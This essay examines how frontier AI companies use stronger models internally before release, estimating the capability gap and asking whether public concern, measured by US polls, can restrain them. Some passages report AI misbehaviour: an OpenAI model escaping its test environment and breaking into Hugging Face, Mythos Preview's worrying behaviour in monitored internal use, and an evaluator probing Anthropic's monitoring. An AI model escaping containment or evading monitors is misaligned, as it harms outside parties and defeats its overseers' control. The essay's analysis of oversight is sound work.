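# Secret frontier AI development and the limits of public concern about deployed systems

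## Unreleased, undisclosed and concealed AI systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and most people know them through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models behind these products spend months inside their companies before the public can use them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary on the security of such systems. During that time, staff test and refine each model and use it themselves, mainly to write software and help build the next model. Outsiders often do not know that the model exists.

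Public opinion may do less to keep AI companies careful if people judge AI by the products they can try. Their views may lag behind the systems the companies already run, and any pressure they exert may target the wrong model.

### From training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a useful example because the company described the model's history in an April 2026 system card, the long technical report that developers publish about their systems.

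In pretraining, the first stage of development, a neural network learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Only staff can use a model at this stage, and they mostly test snapshots saved during training. Early signs suggested that Mythos Preview would be very strong, so people inside the company had some idea of its power long before there was a product to discuss.

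Later training, called post-training, turns the raw predictor into an assistant. Anthropic trains its assistants towards the values in a document it calls a constitution. By this stage, several versions of the model exist, including a "helpful only" version with no safeguards, which Anthropic used in some of its tests for catastrophic risk.

For the first time, Anthropic set aside 24 hours for an alignment review, a check on whether a model behaves as its makers intend, before staff at large could use the model. It feared that Mythos Preview might damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control. Some officials and specialists outside the company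 now knew of the model and could test it, but not use it for their own work.

The tests showed that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic therefore made the system card public but gave access to the model only to selected organisations that maintain important software, for use in cyber defence only.

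General release is the last stage. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 essay from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out that Mythos Preview had not reached it four months after its first internal use. The public got Anthropic's Fable instead. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the conservative US think tank America First Policy Institute, describes Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in cybersecurity, biology and AI research. So a general release does not always give the public the company's strongest version.

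### What counts as internal deployment

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available "for access and/or usage exclusively for the developing organization". The paper also uses the term "privileged access" for who may use the model before outsiders can, whether the whole company, a few teams, a handful of leaders or other AI systems. "Privileged application" refers to what those users do with it, from casual queries to handing over the work of entire teams.

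Because Apollo's definition includes the word "exclusively", a model that runs a company's training pipeline stops counting as internally deployed on the day the company also releases it to customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the category by task. It counts a model as internally deployed if the model does work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, whether or not customers can also use it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) keeps the exclusivity requirement but separates internally deployed models, which already perform tasks and generate value, from models still in development.

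Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it. An internal-only model is one that the company uses or tests but has not released. A released model such as Fable can also be internally deployed, and a new snapshot on a test server can be internal-only even if the company is not yet using it for real work.

### Three kinds of silence

An unreleased model is unavailable to anyone outside the company except testers. It is also undisclosed if the company has not made its existence or abilities public. Concealment requires a deliberate effort to hide the model's existence or abilities from the public, the authorities or both. Real cases do not fit these definitions neatly.

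OpenAI's mathematics models are unreleased but not secret. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the public could not use that model. In October OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented a much larger set of results from an "internal frontier model", 722 papers according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*. The public therefore knew that such models existed and something about their strength. But OpenAI described the May model as a general-purpose reasoner, and its proof does not show how well it can break into computers, so disclosing one of a model's abilities can leave the others undisclosed.

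The America First Policy Institute uses the term "undisclosed models" for models that only staff know about. Its example is a hypothetical "Mythos 5.5". In June 2026 the US government placed export controls on two Anthropic models by name, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Those controls would not have covered a stronger successor, so foreign employees could have used it. The institute also cites reports that a real successor finished training late that month.

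A company can have an unreleased model without hiding it. Companies train new models constantly, and the institute says release is delayed because engineers need weeks to prepare a model for the public. Concealment would require a further step, such as sealing off the team that works on the model or giving an official an evasive answer. Outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart, so the difference has little effect on what the public knows before release, though it matters a good deal for blame and for the law.

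A developer can also disclose a model to a government but not to the public. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which federal agencies can test a powerful model for up to 30 days before its developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. During that window, officials may be using a model that has not been disclosed to the public. Few people would call this concealment if the release then goes ahead. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay of April 2025, predicts a less innocent case, in which a company builds a system that matches the best humans at every cognitive task and tells the White House but almost no one else, because its leaders fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down. Anyone who calls a system concealed therefore needs to specify from whom. Test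 results shared only with officials cannot inform public concern.

### Why the strongest model is usually an internal one

Part of the reason is that a model has to exist before anyone can teach it to refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure that makes it cheap enough to serve, and tune it for the tasks customers care about. The America First Policy Institute lists these as the ordinary causes of delay and gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which the company announced in December 2024 and released four months later. Meanwhile, the company continues training its next model. On the day of a release, the public may briefly have the best model, until a newer one inside the company overtakes it.

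Companies may also choose to lengthen the delay before release. Stix and colleagues argue that the most valuable use of a very capable model may be to automate the work of the company's own researchers, its scarcest labour, and that selling the model would give competitors the same advantage. They expect that some systems will only ever be used internally. The start-up Safe Superintelligence has announced that its only product will be a safe superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, so any models it builds before then would presumably stay internal. A company may also hold back a model because it is dangerous, as with Mythos Preview. However, companies earn money from models that people can use, and Stix and colleagues themselves describe frequent launches. They predicted from companies' incentives that companies would taper off releases, but there was little public evidence for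 this in 2025.

Internal copies may also run with fewer safeguards. Kwon and Casper give three reasons: the users are employees rather than anonymous strangers, the company controls the environment, and a model without refusals and filters is more useful for research. Such a model may also be allowed to read the company's code, change experimental code or start training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do. Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of this was speculation, since no public evidence showed which permissions internal systems held.

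The Mythos Preview documents confirm that a version without safeguards existed, and that Anthropic checked the model before wide internal use and monitored it afterwards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the most worrying behaviour appeared only after the 24-hour review, during monitored internal use. Anthropic's monitoring detected that behaviour, but the people who worked with the least finished versions were its own staff, using its own systems.

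### The argument in five premises

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published an early version of this argument in January 2025. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* objected that companies' safety policies focused on tests before release, as if AI were a car or a toy that mainly endangers its buyer, when theft, misuse by staff and misbehaviour by the model can all happen earlier. Others have since added to the argument. The full version has five premises and concludes that the public, by watching released AI, can neither keep track of the strongest systems nor restrain the companies that build them. If one premise is only partly true, a weaker conclusion may still hold. For instance, good company reports might let the public follow internal models but still leave it with no power over them.

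1. Companies use stronger systems internally before they release them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats this as often true of the most advanced systems. The premise would fail if companies released models as soon as they had trained them, or released them before using them for research. The AI Futures Project recommends the latter for models that can nearly or fully automate AI research.

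2. The gap is large enough to matter. Estimates run from about two months to nine, but a calendar gap, the time between a capability's first existence and its release, settles little by itself. What counts is the capability gap, the difference in ability at one moment between the best internal model and the best released one. If progress were so smooth that anyone could predict the internal model from the public one, even a long delay would do little harm. A sudden new ability, of the kind Anthropic found in Mythos Preview, would make a short delay serious.

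3. Public concern forms mainly on what companies have released. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Americans who hear that AI will transform their lives, look at their own experience and wonder what the fuss is about, while the companies' warnings draw on models that nobody else has seen. Polls or campaigns that moved in response to an unreleased model would tell against this. So would evidence that people worry about where AI is heading more than about the chatbot they used last week.

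4. The means by which concern restrains companies attach to release. Kwon and Casper trace this to product regulation, where duties begin when a product enters the market, and they observe that user reports, outside research and press coverage also begin there. If the premise holds, concern may even backfire. The AI Futures Project warns that delaying public release, without also slowing development and internal use, widens the gap. On the other side, a law that binds internal use would weaken the premise. California has one that mentions such use, and whether the European Union's AI Act covers it remains an open question, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Pressure on the company itself, through its investors or employees, would not depend on release either.

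5. No other channel makes up for this. Kwon and Casper hold that information about internal systems flows outward only when companies choose to share it. There are several candidates to prove them wrong: company reports, leaks, whistleblowers, government testers, and outside evaluators who work inside a company for a time. Charnock and colleagues mention one such evaluator, David Rein of METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses. To defeat the premise, a channel would have to cover models that the company would rather not discuss, and deliver the news to someone able to act on it before the next model arrives.

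## How far internal models are ahead of public ones

The argument's first two claims, that companies use stronger models than they sell and that the difference is large, can be checked against dates and test scores. This evidence is thin and comes mostly from the companies, but it supports the first claim well. Estimates of the difference range from a few weeks of progress to most of a year.

### The known cases

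The length of the gap between internal and public models depends on which events mark its start and end. It can start when pretraining finishes, when staff begin using the model or when outsiders first hear of it, and end when the company announces the model or releases it as a product. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not make clear which one he meant, so the lag between training and release could have been anywhere from two to nine months.

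The two longest gaps with usable dates both come from OpenAI. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say GPT-4 was released about seven months after its pretraining ended. They give a gap of ten months for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. They count from November 2023, by which time a system called Q* existed, so the ten months are a better measure of how long OpenAI had the underlying technique than of how long it had the model it released.

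In August 2025, AI Frontiers gave another example from OpenAI, a model that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and would stay internal for months. More recently, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. That model and the one behind OpenAI's October mathematics papers were both still internal on 24 November, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The length of these gaps is therefore not yet known.

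| Model | Count starts | Count ends | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months | Buck and Anders |
| o1 | Q* in existence, November 2023 | Release, September 2024 | About 10 months | Buck and Anders |
| o3 | Announcement, December 2024 | Release, April 2025 | 4 months | America First Policy Institute |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement, July 2025 | No release by late August 2025 | "Months" still to come | AI Frontiers |
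| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Test results published, April 2026 | Just over a month | Anthropic |
| Mythos Preview to Fable | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Fable, a weaker version, available by June 2026 | Under 4 months | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's October mathematics model | Results published, 6 October 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks | Mills |
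| "Research" version of Claude | Riemann proof, November 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | Weeks so far | Mills |

Averaging these rows would be a mistake. The figures for o3, the olympiad model and the two models of autumn 2026 are minimums, because they count from each model's announcement, and the models existed before then. But the GPT-4 figure includes months of post-training and safety work, before the model became the one OpenAI released.

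More seriously, the table can include only models that somebody eventually disclosed. If a company trains a model, uses it for three months and replaces it with a better one, outsiders may never learn when any of this happened. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives an idea of how many such models there might be. A Chinese news report, 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), lists four unreleased models from the assessment's appendix. Anthropic finished one in 2022 and the other three, labelled Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October 2026. Outsiders have dates for these three only because Anthropic opened some of its internal data to METR.

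However, a list of famous cases probably overstates the typical gap among models that were released, because people write about a ten-month delay and ignore a routine release six weeks after training. Only the companies could supply the full set of training and release dates needed to measure the typical gap.

### Two estimates of the typical gap

In an April 2025 AI Futures Project essay on secret training, Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that a frontier capability usually exists for three to nine months before it is announced to the public. He gave no calculation. He said the essay had been in draft for a year, so the guess may largely reflect the period of GPT-4 and o1. He expected the gap to grow, partly because AI that automates research would let a company work with fewer people knowing about it.

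Buck and Anders think the period of long gaps has ended, at least for now. In their view, competition pushes companies to release models fairly quickly after training and evaluating them, and would probably now keep OpenAI from holding back a leading model for seven months. Even with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had no plans to release at the time of writing, outsiders could read test results about a month after internal use began. Buck and Anders also point out that insiders get surprised too. The reaction to ChatGPT in 2022 astonished the people who had built it.

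In their post, Buck guesses that access to one company's private information would help him about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. The estimate covers everything an employee learns, so it doesn't measure how far internal models are ahead. Buck ranks knowledge of safety training and of how the company behaves above knowledge of model capabilities. He is also a researcher who talks to AI company staff all the time, and the figure would be higher for somebody who follows AI through the newspapers.

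The two estimates conflict less than they seem to. Kokotajlo starts counting when a capability first exists, while Buck and Anders start when training and evaluation are finished, which can be months later. Mythos Preview fits both accounts. Its test results came out soon after staff could use it, but the public had to wait until about June for a weakened related model. For 2026, three or four months seems a reasonable central guess for the gap between first internal use and general release, though it rests on little more than that one case.

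### From months to capability

To turn a calendar gap into a capability gap, one needs a measure of ability and its rate of growth.

The most widely used measure comes from METR. Its staff pay human experts to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run an AI model on the same tasks and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human completion time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that predicted chance is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may need only minutes.

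Suppose the horizon doubles every *d* months, and the best released model matches what the company had internally *L* months ago. Then the internal horizon is longer than the public one by a factor of

**capability gap = 2^(L/d)**

If the public model lags the internal one by six months and the horizon doubles every six months, the internal model can handle tasks twice as long as the public one can. If the horizon doubles every three months, the factor is 4, and if it doubles every month and a half, the factor is 16. For a fixed lag, halving the doubling time squares the factor.

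In METR's original data, from before it enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025 (METR, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, gives its latest estimate of the doubling time as about 3.6 months (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.5 months |
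|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 16 |
| 9 months | 2.4 | 5.7 | 64 |

A delay of three to nine months, Kokotajlo's range, therefore meant a capability gap of 1.3 to 2.4 times at the old pace and means one of 1.8 to 5.7 times at the current pace. A company that cut its delay from six months to three as the pace increased would still have the same gap.

The lag also grows between releases. If each model is *L* months old when it comes out, and the next one follows *r* months later, the lag just before that next release is *L* + *r*. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. With releases at that interval, a three-month lag grows to 5.5 months before the next release brings it back to three. At the current doubling time, the capability gap therefore varies between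 a factor of 1.8 and a factor of 2.9.

The formula assumes that internal models improve at the same pace as public ones and that a released model keeps all the abilities it had inside the company. The second assumption is false for Fable, whose abilities were deliberately reduced, so the formula understates the gap in the areas where danger is greatest.

### What task length fails to capture

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes several limits of the measure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no clear test of success. Models do worse on messier work. The human times come from people new to the task, so a two-hour task may take much less time for someone who knows the project. By May 2026 the tasks were nearly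 too easy to measure the best models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. For Opus 4.6, the central estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

The formula needs only the doubling time, which is more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, including the uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the 3.6-month doubling time is also stable to within 10%, a six-month lag gives a factor between 2.9 and 3.6. METR may have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but the analysis did not test for this.

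A doubling may not always represent the same amount of progress, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily each time task length doubles. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The usual assumption holds fairly well outside that range, so this problem matters less for current models, whose horizons are far past 30 minutes.

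Records of real work raise a more damaging objection. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google report about tasks inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would cancel out of the formula, but Naam also found that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that finding is right, the doubling time for real work is longer than 3.6 months, and an internal model's practical advantage is smaller than the table suggests.

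Average task length can also miss a sudden new ability. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and judged it a roughly on-trend advance, although the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit. Yet Anthropic had already judged its predecessor, Mythos Preview, too good at breaking into software for general release. A model can stay close to the trend and still gain an ability that affects everyone who uses a computer. Which abilities only internal models have probably matters more for public concern than whether their average lead is a factor of two or three.

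### Internal and public scores side by side

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a comparison without guessing at a lag. It uses an index called AECI, which combines many benchmark results into one score. According to 新智元, the internal Model 4 scored 178.6. Among Anthropic's public models, Opus 5.5 scored 174.5 and Mythos 5.1 172.5. So in early November 2026, the best internal model on the list was 4.1 points ahead of the best public one.

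*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post by a reader who redrew METR's graph, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year. At that rate, 4.1 points is about seven weeks of progress. By the same method, dprkay found that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 were 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, a lead of about three weeks. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, a seven-week lead means tasks about 1.4 times as long.

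That lead is modest, which is hard to reconcile with the "far more powerful" internal models that Mills's sources describe, unless newer models have moved further ahead or the index doesn't measure what impressed those sources. Both are plausible. The existing benchmarks can barely measure Model 4, and dprkay stresses that the error bars are very big. The comparison also covers only one company at one moment. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the published scores are only the part of the evidence that Anthropic was willing to release.

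Even a small lead can change what outsiders conclude about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old pace. That explanation no longer fits once the internal models are included, and the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress rises from about 1.7 times to 1.9. People who saw only released models could have been just two months behind on AI capabilities and still have missed the acceleration.

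Releasing every model immediately would not close the gap completely. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that AI companies run their systems with about 10,000 times more computing power than ordinary users do. The figure is rough, but a company that can run thousands of copies of a public model on one problem will get results that a subscriber cannot.

### Reasons to release and to hold back

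Whether the gap will widen depends largely on what companies gain from releasing their best models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects them to gain less and less, arguing that the drawbacks of release are growing while the benefits shrink. His essay of 2 December, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, proposes tying internal use to public release.

To release a model, a company has to design an interface and deal with lawyers and the press, in addition to the safeguards, hosting and extra training that ordinarily delay a release. Some of the extra training, such as teaching the model to design slides, doesn't help the company's own researchers. All this takes people and time away from building the next model, and the loss grows as AI speeds up research. Patel adds that companies may fear a public or government backlash if each release threatens more jobs.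 He also thinks a leading company would earn far more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by getting a little more use out of its current models.

Companies already use some AI systems that they don't release, though on a small scale. In 2025 Google's engineers had an internal-only coding assistant trained on the company's own code, according to AI Frontiers.

Patel's argument is weakest on money. A company needs to stay in business until it reaches superintelligence, and customers help pay for the computing power it uses along the way. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August 2026 and attribute its growth to coding and similar work. They also judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two models that anyone can download, can do many of the same tasks. A company that stopped improving its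 public models would soon be charging a premium for work that customers could get done elsewhere at a fraction of the price. Internal use is expensive too. dprkay cites OpenAI figures according to which a researcher at the 90th percentile was using $7,500 of AI a day by mid-August, about double the level five weeks earlier.

Companies also did not slow their releases in 2026. By early May, METR's list of public models included GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. METR published its pre-release test of Mythos 5 on 9 June and its pre-release test of Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, on 1 September (METR, 2026). Opus 5.5 also came out in September. This looks much more like the competition that Buck and Anders describe than like a shift to secret development.

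However, frequent releases do not prove that the gap is small. A company can release a model every ten weeks and still keep the next two internal. To compete, it only has to sell something better than its rivals sell, which may be well short of its best. How large a gap it can maintain therefore depends on its lead. While several companies are close together, none can hold back much. If one gets far ahead, perhaps because its AI speeds up its research, it could keep most of that lead internal and lose few customers. Buck and Anders expect the same reversal in that case, so their disagreement with Patel is mainly about timing.

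A company can also keep earning money without selling its strongest system. It can sell a reduced version, as Anthropic did with Fable, or a finished product that reveals little about the model inside. Buck and Anders already see a shift toward such products in coding tools and research assistants. Either approach would let the capability gap widen while new releases continued on schedule, and people who judge progress by those releases would have no reason to notice.

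## What public concern responds to and what it constrains

People who judge AI by released models may not notice a growing gap between those models and internal ones, but they can still worry about where the technology is going, and vote. The argument's third premise is that public concern is mainly a response to released models, and its fourth is that this concern constrains companies mainly in what they release. Polls from 2025 and 2026 support the third premise for some worries and contradict it for others. The fourth is nearly true of pressure from customers and most lawsuits, but much less true of elections and legislation.

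### What the polls found

Most of the detailed polling is American. In February, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 63% said too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, put a similar question to 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and the figure was 64% (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

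The Pew and AP-NORC figures match partly because of how the questions were worded. Pew let people answer that they were not sure, and without the 16% who did, its figure would be 75%. AP-NORC recorded almost no undecided answers and asked specifically about AI in the United States. A third pollster, YouGov (2026), got 71% in May. All three found a clear majority, but their questions differ too much to show whether worry rose during the year.

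Measuring a trend requires the same pollster to repeat the same question. The longest such series is in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its latest round surveyed 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a survey, run with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good. Its 2026 round ran from 4 to 11 May, according to the Turkish news site Harici.

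Quinnipiac University asks people whether AI does more harm or good in their day-to-day lives. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* gives the spring result, from 1,397 adults, and Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the autumn result.

| Share of US adults who | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
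| are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| expect AI to mean fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | – | – | – | 64% | – | 71% |
| say AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| expect more harm than good in their own daily lives (HotHardware, Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | – | – | – | 44% | 55% in March, 53% in September |

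Gallup found that concern had eased by 2025 and risen again by 2026, while Pew found little change after 2023. More people choose the middle answer in Gallup's survey than in Pew's (52% against 37%), so a modest change in mood may move more of Gallup's respondents into or out of the negative group. In both surveys, Americans were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023.

At METR's older rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of task that the best public models could handle grew about tenfold between the summers of 2023 and 2025. Over the same two years, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI went from 52% to 50%. So general concern does not follow capability closely, even when anyone can try the models.

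### Which worries depend on released products

The most useful ranking of specific worries comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July how AI would affect various areas of life over the next ten years. Respondents were most negative about privacy, followed by children's safety online, jobs and the accuracy of online news.

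| Worry | Share of US adults | Would the worry remain if companies released nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data security | 69% expect a negative impact (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Partly. Products collect much of the data, but a company can run an internal model on data it already holds |
| Children's safety online | 61% expect a negative impact (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Mostly not. Children meet chatbots and AI-made content through products |
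| Jobs | 58% expect a negative impact (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Partly. Other employers need to buy access, but an AI company can replace its own staff |
| Accuracy of online news | 51% expect a negative impact (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Mostly not. People make false articles and images with tools they can obtain |
| Local data centres | 61% oppose new ones (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | Yes. Training and internal use need them too |
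| Threat to human survival | 73% are very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll) | Yes. A model can escape or sabotage its developer's systems before release |

The last two rows come from differently worded questions, so their percentages do not belong in the same ranking as the first four.

Loss of control is especially hard to rank. Annenberg did not ask about it, and in other polls the result depends on the alternatives offered. Most people agree that losing control of AI would be bad, but fewer put it first. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own. A Politico poll that asked for people's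 biggest concern got more everyday answers. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% blackouts and 21% job losses.

Data centres are the clearest case of public opinion responding to something people can see. Opposition to new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a change in the sample cannot explain the rise. Their overall view of AI hardly changed, with 42% expecting it to have a negative impact on the country in spring and 39% in summer.

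Data centres are one of the few visible signs of internal AI development. They look the same from outside whether they are used to serve customers or to train a model that nobody outside the company will use. But neighbours mostly object to electricity bills, noise and land use, and they would object just as strongly if the software inside were harmless.

Annenberg found that 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. This suggests that worry doesn't come mainly from using released models, though some non-users probably avoid AI because they dislike it. Heavy users were about as pessimistic as everyone else about jobs and privacy. They may like the tools they use and still dislike what they think AI will do to the labour market.

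Many people also form their opinions without trying the strongest public models. In February, about half of American adults told Pew that they never used chatbots. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of adults had used ChatGPT and only 6% had used Anthropic's Claude. The gap between what the typical voter has tried and the best released model may therefore be larger than the gap between that model and the best internal one.

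### ChatGPT and the model behind it

The largest jump in concern about AI in Pew's surveys followed the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022 with a model from its GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI already had the much stronger GPT-4, which had finished pretraining in August. In mid-December, Pew found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited, almost the same as in 2021. By the following summer, the figure was 52%.

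For those first months the public could not react to GPT-4, because hardly anyone outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft knew what it could do. When people began paying attention, they were looking at the weaker system. Some then used GPT-4 without knowing it, because Microsoft built an early version into its Bing chatbot in February 2023 but confirmed this only when OpenAI announced the model on 14 March.

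Public concern may depend more on a product becoming popular than on outsiders having access to a model. Developers had been able to use GPT-3.5 models through OpenAI's paid service since earlier in 2022, but the general public took little notice until OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free and needed no programming.

Warnings are another possible cause of the 14-point rise. Between Pew's two surveys, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and leading AI scientists signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Both were about systems that did not exist yet. Pew's surveys were more than seven months apart, too far to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. But the warnings probably reached a much larger audience because so many people had just tried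 ChatGPT.

### Why attention rises and falls

The economist Anthony Downs described a common pattern of public attention that he called the issue-attention cycle. *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) uses it to explain the sudden American interest in pollution. At first, experts are alarmed about a problem but the public is not, although conditions may already be very bad. Then a dramatic event makes people notice, and they are frightened but confident that society can fix it. Later they learn how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over. After that the problem gets only occasional attention, though the agencies and programmes that began during the excitement often survive.

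Downs expected this to happen when a problem hurts a minority, comes from arrangements that benefit the majority or a powerful few, and stops being exciting. A model used only inside a company meets the first condition almost perfectly, because it may hurt nobody outside until something goes badly wrong. The company could train, use and replace such a model without the problem leaving Downs's first stage.

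AI as a whole fits his cycle less well, as Pew found no decline in concern after 2023. However, Downs was writing about attention, and people answering a poll have to think about AI even if they hadn't that week. Half the country could remain worried while few people wrote to a politician about it. And if someone in most families lost a job to AI, the problem would no longer be confined to a minority, and there would be less reason to expect interest to fade.

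In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, dramatic events that he called focusing events. He defined a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or group, or shows that greater harm to them is possible, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. One of his main cases was the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the spill, and passed the Oil Pollution Act the year after. Birkland also found that an event has more effect when organised groups are ready to use it.

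The condition about timing is the hardest for internal models to meet. When a public chatbot does something alarming, users can post it before the company has prepared a statement, but when an internal model does the same thing, the company finds out first and can decide whether, when and how to announce it. An internal accident is much more likely to become a focusing event if it harms someone outside the company, who then has their own reasons to talk.

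### Opinion before and after July 2026

One such accident came to light in July 2026. An OpenAI model that the public could not use had escaped from its test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

National polls do not show a clear effect from the break-in. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected harm was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference well within sampling error. But the question was about day-to-day life, and a break-in at a company most people had never heard of did not affect most people's daily lives. A person could have found the news terrifying and still given Quinnipiac the same answer.

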